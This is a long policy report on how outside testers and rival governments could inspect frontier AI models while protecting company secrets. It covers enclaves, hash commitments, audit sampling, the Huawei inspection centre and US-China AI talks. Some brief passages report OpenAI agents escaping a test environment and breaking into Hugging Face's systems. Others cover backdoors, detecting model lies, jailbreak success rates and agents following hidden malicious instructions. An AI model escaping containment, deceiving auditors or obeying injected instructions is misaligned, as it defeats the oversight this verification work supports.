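| Training methods | Improve its own models | Help its own developers catch up |
| Training data | Copy how the company chose and prepared the data | Learn what dangerous material the model has seen |
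| Customer information | Approach the company's customers | Read confidential work by officials and firms |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Use them to win customers | Attack the model or its users |

Developers have most reason to fear hostile states when protecting model weights, customer information and unpatched weaknesses. A domestic competitor that used stolen weights would risk a ruinous lawsuit, but a foreign intelligence service would not. Competitors are the more immediate worry for training methods and data. A tester could pass on a method by accident. Some evaluators work for several developers, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may carry know-how from one to another.

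Model weights would still be at risk if companies kept outside testers out. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that developers could defend against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, but that defending against the best-funded states would take at least five years and require government help. Insiders are also a serious danger. A court convicted a former Google engineer of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American technology firms.

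Companies also worry about their legal position at home. A test report could help a plaintiff prove that a company knew about a danger. Competition authorities might suspect collusion if developers share information with each other. Documents a company gives to a US agency may become public, because anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency decides what qualifies, and a court may overrule it.

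### The distillation accusations

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office sent federal agencies a memo about the copying of AI models through distillation. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract abilities from American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have told a House committee that they detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

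In the quoted words, Kratsios accused entities based in China of the copying but did not claim that Beijing ordered or endorsed it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) went further by calling them "China-backed actors". According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memo acknowledged that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, though they can do about as well on selected tests at lower cost.

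The memo was not a binding rule and carried no sanctions, according to The Next Web. Under it, agencies were to share intelligence with developers, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. A bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the day before would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

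An academic critique from Fudan University in Shanghai described the memo as part of a new round of technology controls. It attributed the American response to unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. The critique was not an official reply from Beijing.

Distillation is a weaker argument against outside testing than it may seem. Axios explains that distillers query a model millions of times, and they can do so through the same service as ordinary customers. A tester who asks a few thousand questions collects much less material. A company can cap queries to reduce the risk further, but Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

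### Levels of access

The more access testers have, the more they can learn about a model, but the more the company exposes.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether users can easily get dangerous help | Little beyond what customers will see after release |
| Queries without safeguards | Roughly how much dangerous help the model can give | A tool that a dishonest tester could misuse |
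| Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's examples | Whether someone could bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Ways to bypass safeguards |
| Internal inspection | Whether the model's calculations show signs of deception or hidden abilities | Design details and possibly some of the weights |
| On-site work | Whether records and procedures match the company's claims | Security arrangements, internal disputes and plans |

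Testers with only query access cannot try every prompt, so they may miss a backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase. When a model refuses a dangerous request, removing its safeguards helps testers find out whether it could carry out the request. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps, because it may show that the model had the answer and withheld it.

Some technical information that looks harmless can reveal how a model is built. For example, testers can estimate a model's abilities more accurately if they see the probability it assigned to each possible next word. But researchers have used these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues say a company can reduce this risk by letting testers run approved analyses on its own servers, so that the weights never leave those servers.

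On-site work can also cover the company's conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see incident reports, risk assessments, meeting notes and records of computing use. These might show that a company ignored a warning, which querying its model could not reveal.

Deeper access does not always help auditors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model's internal workings they could see.

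One task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger auditing networks helped with this more than deeper access did. Another was to detect when a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Deeper access mattered most for this task, because faking many layers of internal calculations is harder than changing an output.

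The auditors also tried to detect lies by four large language models. For most of the models, nearly all the benefit of internal access came from seeing a single layer. With full access and the most data, the auditors averaged 0.99 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing) on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds.

These results suggest that a company can sometimes offer more queries instead of access to its model's internals. But access mattered most for detecting faked answers, which may be what a rival government worries about most. That experiment used small models built for the purpose, so results might differ for frontier models.

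The right level of access also depends on the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest query access for a minor update and internal inspection for a large jump in ability. Deeper testing takes longer, and evaluators often get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

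### Secure environments

Company staff who see a test's questions could train the model to answer them or, if the testers work for a government, learn what that government fears. Testers could keep their questions private by running the test on their own computers, but then the company would have to give them the model's weights. Running the test in a secure enclave can keep both the questions and the weights private. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

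On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), what it called the world's first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the non-profit whose PySyft software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the weights.

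Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method:

1. One side starts an enclave on a rented computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
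3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expected.
4. The developer uploads the weights, and the tester uploads the questions. Each also uploads the program code it needs and may black out secret parts. PySyft's tools check that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. Both sides review the visible code. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

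The August tests did not fully follow this design. Gemini's code relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them was too big a job, so the testers could not inspect all of the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google also owned the cloud service and provided the system that verified the chip's signature, so the testers had to trust Google more than they would under the ideal design.

*Double Blind Evals* is good evidence that two organisations could use an enclave to protect real secrets, but it does not give Gemini's scores or show how safe the model is. Most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined. The test used a small model on a single advanced chip. Frontier models would need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They put the computing overhead at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code reviews now cause most of the delay.

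Even a perfect enclave can't show that the test questions were good or that the model inside is the one customers or soldiers use. It also protects secrets only if the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider don't work together to break it. In August the chips came from Intel and NVIDIA, so a Chinese tester would have to believe that neither American company was secretly helping the US government.

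In March 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways of testing AI that keep the model, data or questions confidential, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). The announcement described the aims and mentioned PySyft but reported no results. In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI had used PySyft in a trial with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data. If the US centre and UK AISI both adopted the method, they could test a company's model without showing each other their most sensitive questions.

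### Cryptographic commitments

A company may worry that an inspector will leak a record, while the inspector worries that the company will alter it before an inspection. A cryptographic commitment lets the company keep the record secret for now and prove later that it has not changed it:

1. The company adds a long random number to the record and calculates a hash of the two together.
2. It publishes the hash with the date but keeps the record and the number secret.
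3. When the inspection comes, it gives both to the inspector.
4. The inspector recalculates the hash. If it matches the published one, the record is the same as on the day of publication.

The random number prevents guessing. If the record said only "passed" or "failed", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

Publishing hashes could strengthen a kind of assurance that companies already give. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once assured METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results. METR had to take the company's word. If OpenAI had published a hash of its results before seeing METR's findings, an inspector could have checked later that OpenAI had not changed its results to match.

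Publishing a hash of a record does not show that the record is true. If an employee invents a test result and the company publishes its hash, the hash will still match the invented result years later. The company can also refuse to reveal the record, or publish hashes of several versions and reveal only the most flattering one. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best score. If the developer had been required to publish a hash for each version before testing it, outsiders would have known that 26 results were missing.

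Governments can use commitments too. A tester could publish a hash of its questions and pass mark before receiving a model. The company could then check that officials had not changed the standard after seeing the answers.

### Random sampling

An inspector rarely has time to check every entry in a large log, and the company may not want to reveal them all. Checking a random sample keeps most of the log confidential while making widespread falsehoods hard to hide.

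If 5% of the entries in a log are false, an inspector who checks 59 randomly chosen entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, because the chance that all 59 are true is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The size of the log makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, the number of checks n needed for a 95% chance of finding one is:

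n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

If 1% of the entries are false, the inspector needs 299 checks, and if 0.1% are false, 2,995. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare false entries. If a company falsified only one entry out of 100,000, such as one about a dangerous accident, an inspector making 59 checks would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Sampling also can't reveal a test that the company left out of the log. Inspectors might notice the gap by comparing the log with records of computing use, where large tests leave traces. They also need a way to tell whether an entry is false, such as repeating the test in a secure environment. Even if an entry proves false, it may be an honest mistake.

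The company must not know in advance which entries the inspector will check. It can hash each entry separately, with a different random number for each, and publish the full list of hashes. The inspector then picks 59 at random, and the company reveals only those, so the other entries stay secret. The company cannot alter the chosen entries after learning the choice, because they would no longer match the published hashes.

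### Legal protection

These methods can't protect a company from a lawsuit or a penalty. Gekker and colleagues interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held a workshop on what would most improve AI security. Information sharing ranked second. They also suggest several legal measures that are not current law. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to developers, and they disclose that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations.

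Gekker and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from liability when they report problems in good faith. Companies that fear their own government may use test results against them would then have less reason to stay silent. The protection should cover the reporting but not the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could report a known danger and then ignore it without legal penalty.

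Confidentiality rules would specify who may see the information and what they may do with it. Gekker and colleagues want enforceable rules that allow recipients to use shared information only to reduce risks. Such rules could keep test results out of contract disputes with the military. Charnock and colleagues suggest practical safeguards: temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of which files a tester opened.

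Antitrust law prevents competitors from colluding at customers' expense. Gekker and colleagues list it among the barriers to sharing and recommend keeping security work separate from commercial coordination. Guidance from competition authorities could, for example, allow developers to warn each other about a new jailbreak but not to discuss prices. An agreement to delay releases would be harder to judge, because it might protect the public but also shield the companies from competition.

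A company's legal protections are strongest in its home country. An American safe harbour would not bind a British court, and a company has little hope of enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a Chinese ministry. When inspectors come from a rival government, the company has to rely more on limiting what they see, as chemical companies do during visits by foreign inspectors.

### When secrecy is an excuse

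Critics suspect, with some basis, that companies use trade secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Three METR researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, which would cover genuine secrets but also almost any embarrassing fact that was not already public.

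Still, the companies' fears have a basis. People have stolen AI secrets, and researchers have shown that limited access can reveal a model's design. OpenAI also had good reason not to publish details that might help someone repeat the attack.

But the danger from outsiders is easy to exaggerate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that industries with very high security needs routinely let private firms review their security, and that Anthropic's information security is already certified by an outside body. Reviewers may also find weaknesses before a thief does, which could make a company safer overall. Small developers have a better case for refusing some reviews, since they may be unable to afford the legal and staff costs.

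One way to tell a real concern from an excuse is to offer the company a test that protects the secret it is worried about. Testers can work on the company's servers if it fears for its model weights, or check a random sample of records if it fears they will leave with too much information. A company that refuses every offer is probably protecting its reputation. But the offers must be realistic. A developer has good reason not to put its best model in an enclave until enclaves can handle the largest models.

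Redactions are harder to judge than refusals, because an honest company and a dishonest one may black out the same page. An agreement could require the company to mark every redaction and give a general reason for it. A reviewer whom the company cannot dismiss could then read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions changed its conclusions.

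## When a foreign government inspects a company

No AI developer appears to have let a rival government test a model before release, and Amodei refused even a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. But governments have inspected foreign companies in other industries, and those inspections are a guide to what a rival could learn from inspecting an AI developer and what could go wrong.

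### How Britain inspected Huawei

In November 2010 Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in the English town of Banbury, under an agreement with the British government. Engineers there searched for flaws in the Huawei products that British phone and broadband companies used. Huawei owned the centre and, according to the telecoms risk specialist Eric Priezkalns, paid to set it up. He thinks the company accepted the scrutiny because it hoped to profit from becoming a dominant supplier to rich countries.

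Huawei employed the staff of its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, but Britain used security vetting to decide who could work there. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) explains that employees needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months, and three had to leave after failing the vetting. A UK government review had also recommended that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, lead the appointment of senior staff.

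The same review proposed the Oversight Board, which began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC, part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Every year Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audits the board reported in 2018, 2019 and 2020 raised no major concerns.

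Britain and Huawei both had secrets to protect. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British security teams had to approve it for sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters had to approve it for storing all of the company's source code, the program text that engineers write.

The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Britain could withhold the full details from Huawei while it protected its own networks. It did so in 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. An AI developer might find such a rule hard to accept from a rival state, because that state's officials would know of a way to attack the developer's model before its own engineers did.

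### What the inspectors found

In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", but its later conclusions were much less favourable.

| Year of testing | Product evaluations | What the board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | It could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the risks |
| 2018 | 39 | Huawei had made no material progress on the faults reported a year earlier |
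| 2019 | 42 | Progress was limited, and inspectors found significantly more flaws than in 2018 |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei had steadily repaired individual faults, but overall quality had not improved |

The pandemic disrupted testing in 2020. The NCSC attributed the rise in 2019 to better inspection and a few badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse.

In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, including weak cryptography and default login details, according to the board's *Annual Report 2019*. Huawei announced that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The NCSC welcomed the money but called it only a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

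The inspectors also struggled to confirm that they were examining the right software. A build process turns source code into a binary, the file that runs on the equipment. An inspector learns little about a phone network from reading source code unless that code produced the binary installed there. The centre therefore tried to build binaries from the source code and compare them with Huawei's.

Huawei's build process made this very difficult. Some of its machines still held code from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same input. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight product builds, but Huawei was still treating each match as a special project. It had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so inspectors could not assume that a result for one version applied to the others. AI testers are similarly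 unsure whether they have the version that customers use.

In 2019 the centre discovered critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to limit the danger. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process. The NCSC then required the company to rewrite the code completely.

Even so, the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further in a statement on 1 April 2019, saying that the board's latest report confirmed that Huawei's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The board had not established that. The NCSC's view concerned only the defects that the centre had identified, and the board wrote in the same report that nobody could be confident that the code the centre examined was the code running in British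 networks.

### Why Britain removed the equipment

In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei in its 5G networks but barred it from supplying the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the equipment linking users' devices to the network at 35%. Six months later ministers reversed that decision. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and the removal of all existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. In 2022 the government made the removal binding by issuing legal notices to 35 operators, as it announced in *Huawei legal notices issued*.

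The government's stated reason was a change in American sanctions. The United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019, but the restrictions usually covered a foreign product only if more than 25% of it was American, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. In May 2020 the United States extended the rules to items made with American technology, however small the American share. The NCSC gave two reasons why this undermined the British arrangement.

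To avoid American technology, Huawei would have to recreate some of the world's most advanced chip-making tools, which would normally take decades. Inspectors would then face equipment built in a hurry with untested tools, and the inspection centre in Banbury was too small to examine it all.

The second concerned the centre itself, which belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. The subsidiary was also on the Entity List, so Huawei might break American law by sending its own inspectors the products and designs they needed. The NCSC concluded that the American action "prevents the effective operation of HCSEC".

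Politics probably mattered too. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), places the ban in the context of American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown on Hong Kong. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

The centre continued in a separate company, though Huawei remained the indirect parent. In its *Annual Report 2021*, the board complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Later, while Huawei equipment was still in British networks, the government closed the board and replaced it with what it called "stronger departmental governance arrangements", as TelcoTitans reported in June 2024.

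### Whether the centre failed

The NCSC said that finding so many faults was a sign of "the model working properly". The evidence supports this claim as far as finding faults goes. British operators knew much more about the weaknesses of their Huawei equipment than they would have without the centre, and the NCSC knew of nobody who had exploited the set of flaws found in 2019.

The centre was less successful at making Huawei improve. The company took 18 months to start replacing an outdated operating system after the NCSC identified the problem. By December 2019 it had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. A company that is told about a fault still needs a reason to fix it. Britain could stop buying Huawei's equipment, but it used this leverage fully only after the sanctions.

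Inspection had a mixed effect on trust. It lowered Britain's opinion of Huawei's engineering but weakened the suspicion that the Chinese state had planted the faults. Rivals benefit from being able to tell incompetence from sabotage. But the inspectors could examine only the products they received, so they could not establish what Beijing might order Huawei to do in a future crisis.

A third government that was not party to the arrangement also disrupted it. The US government could do the same if an American developer let in Chinese inspectors, since it controls exports of frontier models and has already interrupted access for Britain, a close ally.

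An AI version would be harder to set up for other reasons. A direct copy would put an American company's model weights in a building in China, with employees vetted by Chinese intelligence. No recent American administration would be likely to allow that, though secure enclaves might eventually let inspectors examine a model without holding its weights. Beijing also has less to offer, because Huawei wanted British customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China.

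Staffing would also limit inspections. In 2018 the Banbury centre had 38 employees and completed 39 product evaluations, about one per employee, along with three studies of whole networks. AI companies may release several models in a month, so an inspector who needed a year for each would usually be testing one the company had already replaced.

### Showing source code to governments

In January 2003 Microsoft launched the Government Security Program, a lighter form of inspection that let approved governments read the Windows source code for free. Russia joined that month, and China joined in February. Microsoft had a commercial motive, because many governments were considering Linux, a rival operating system whose code anyone could read.

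The programme kept Microsoft in contact with both governments for years, and in 2010 the company extended its Russian agreement to newer products. But the programme did not secure China's lasting confidence. In May 2014 the Chinese central government barred Windows 8 from new official computers. By then Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had disclosed how American intelligence obtained data through American technology companies. Even full access to the Windows source code might not have eased any worries Chinese officials had about Microsoft's obligations to Washington.

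Source code also reveals little about intentions. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake. Reading an AI model's weights would reveal even less.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened its code to inspection after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its products in September 2017. The company announced a transparency programme a month later, and in 2018 it opened its first transparency centre in Zurich, where governments and customers could examine its source code and updates. It also moved the processing of some customers' data from Russia to Switzerland. It later opened centres in other countries.

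In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. The department's main concern was that the Russian government could compel a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or misuse its software. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives frequent updates, so passing an inspection does not rule out a harmful update later. Kaspersky objected that the department had based its decision on the political climate and theoretical concerns without properly evaluating its products. It said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify them.

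Both governments had reason to doubt that inspection was enough. When a government inspects a company from a rival state, its main worry is often what the company's own government could force it to do later. A developer can reduce this worry somewhat by letting inspectors check each new version before it goes into use, but only the home government can give assurances about its own orders.

### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors and drug companies resisted

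The chemical industry helped write the rules under which foreign inspectors enter its plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of civilian factories. It covers these factories because many ordinary products, including plastics and pesticides, require chemicals that could also be used in weapons. Companies had good reason to fear that inspectors would learn their recipes.

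Industry representatives joined officials at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and several governments rehearsed inspections at real plants before finishing the treaty. The negotiators settled on managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that let the inspector check a claim without seeing unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another, the inspected side may:

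- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays and equipment that have nothing to do with chemical weapons
- log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state that withholds access to something must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Companies could accept this limit on what could be withheld because the inspectors' question was narrow. A plant manager could show that a tank held no nerve agent without explaining how the company made its best-selling pesticide.

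The American chemical industry later lobbied for the treaty. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the industry's main association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Members of the convention have since accepted thousands of routine inspections, though no state is known to have used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

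The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations. The American pharmaceutical industry strongly opposed routine visits because it feared they would expose its research. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve verification and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

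Some of the difference comes from the science. A military stock of chemical weapons usually takes tonnes of material, large equipment and distinctive ingredients. A biological programme can begin with a tiny sample, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Drug companies would therefore have opened themselves to inspections that gave weaker evidence of compliance. A microbe may also be valuable property, so an inspector who took a sample could take a trade secret with it. By contrast, an inspector who tests only for nerve agent need not learn anything about a company's pesticide.

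The two industries' incentives also differed. Chemical companies stood to lose export sales if their country stayed out, while drug companies saw few comparable benefits in the protocol. The US government also contributed to the protocol's failure because it wanted to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

AI resembles both the chemical and biological fields. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, like a chemical factory. But the finished weights are quick to copy, and like a valuable microbe, they are what the company most needs to protect even though an inspector needs to examine them. The chemical precedent therefore works best for narrow questions about training, such as whether a data centre is running the work its owner declared. Questions about what a finished model can do are closer to the biological case, and companies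 will probably resist them unless testers can get answers without taking the weights away.

Chemical companies also took part years before the treaty was complete. AI developers could start early too, by letting friendly inspectors rehearse a visit, recording which secrets the inspectors learned by accident, and changing the rules before a rival's inspectors arrived.

### Testing a rival's models without permission

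A government doesn't need a company's cooperation to inspect its models if the company publishes their weights, as many Chinese developers do. The United States and Britain can test these open-weight models in secret and learn a good deal about Chinese AI without asking Beijing.

In September 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on 19 benchmarks and found that they performed worse, especially on software engineering and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

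These findings were useful to anyone thinking of using the models. But the centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was superior and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese official could easily have taken the evaluation as advertising for American companies, however good the tests were.

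The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that the model trailed American ones in cyber ability. This finding can calm some of the fears in Washington that China has secretly caught up, but it gives no information about models that Chinese companies or the Chinese military keep private.

Tests run without consent mostly provide information. They give no credible signal of good intentions, because neither Beijing nor the developer has to agree to them. Publishing the weights gives up control over who examines the model, but this is only a weak signal, because even a hostile government might welcome the customers and influence that a popular open model brings.

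The testing government can still use these evaluations to improve relations. It could send the developer its findings before publishing them, as the Banbury centre usually did with Huawei, so that the developer has time to fix dangerous flaws or dispute mistakes. It could run the same tests on its own country's open models and publish those results even when they are embarrassing. It could also leave comparisons of national prestige out of the announcement.

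Open weights are also easier to verify than Huawei's equipment, because two laboratories that download the same file can compare hashes to confirm that they have the identical model. This avoids the problem that the inspectors in Banbury could not solve for years. If the American centre published its methods and its less sensitive questions, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the test on its own computers. The two sides might still argue about what a score means, but neither would have to take the score itself on trust.

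## Opening AI safety talks with a rival government

A government can test a rival's open models without permission, but it cannot compare safety procedures or exchange warnings unless the rival agrees to talk. The United States and China have started official talks on AI twice. The first attempt, under President Biden, led to one formal meeting and a short pledge about nuclear weapons. The second began in 2026, after an American company built a model that alarmed both governments.

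### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the dangers of AI. According to a May 2026 account in the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating a hotline for AI emergencies.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four attendees told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. They said the Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips. This account may mainly reflect the American side's memory, but China's foreign ministry confirmed at the time that its delegation had objected to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

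Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put the pledge in their written accounts of the meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal".

The Lima pledge was narrow, since a state could use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise its commanders and still keep the pledge by leaving the final decision to a person. It was also easy to make, because the United States had announced a similar policy in 2022 and neither government had an obvious reason to let a machine launch its missiles. A hostile government would probably have agreed to it as readily as a peaceful one. The pledge's main value was to show that the two governments could agree on any statement about AI.

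### How a company's model restarted the talks

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, which many in government and industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into bank, hospital and ministry systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, American officials quietly explored reviving the emergency line. At the summit, the two countries agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

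Mythos posed a danger that both governments could picture. A Chinese official who considers runaway AI far-fetched can still worry about an attack on China's banks. The model also showed how far ahead the American companies were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair".

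The Chinese government said little in public over the following months. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether the talks would take place within weeks, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

China and the United States discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during their eighth round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The agenda also included tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the "first dialogue" on the subject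 under the trade mechanism.

Xi visited Washington days later. On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

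Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the account does not mention military AI.

Bessent gave a stronger version the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Trump was vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi favoured some minimum limits but had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026). Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" without giving details, as reported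 in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Speaker | Date | Reported position | Covers military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi, in the official Chinese account | 19 November | AI should always remain under human control | Not explicitly |
| Trump, to NBC | 19 November | At least some minimum limits would be good | Not explicitly |
| Bessent, to CNBC | 20 November | Humans take part in any military decision that involves AI | Yes |
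| Trump, at the White House | 20 November | The two countries will set "joint guardrails" | Not explicitly |

These four accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's describes a military commitment. Even his leaves open whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the rest to the software, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. It would lose much of that speed if commanders had to confirm each strike, but very little if they could approve whole operations.

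The Lima pledge covered far fewer decisions, but both governments put it in writing. Neither government can point to a text from the other that forbids an officer from letting a machine choose its targets, though Beijing could quote Bessent if an American officer did so.

### Whether the November round took place

The dialogue round due in November may not have happened. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks. No other outlet seems to have confirmed the date. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place or been postponed.

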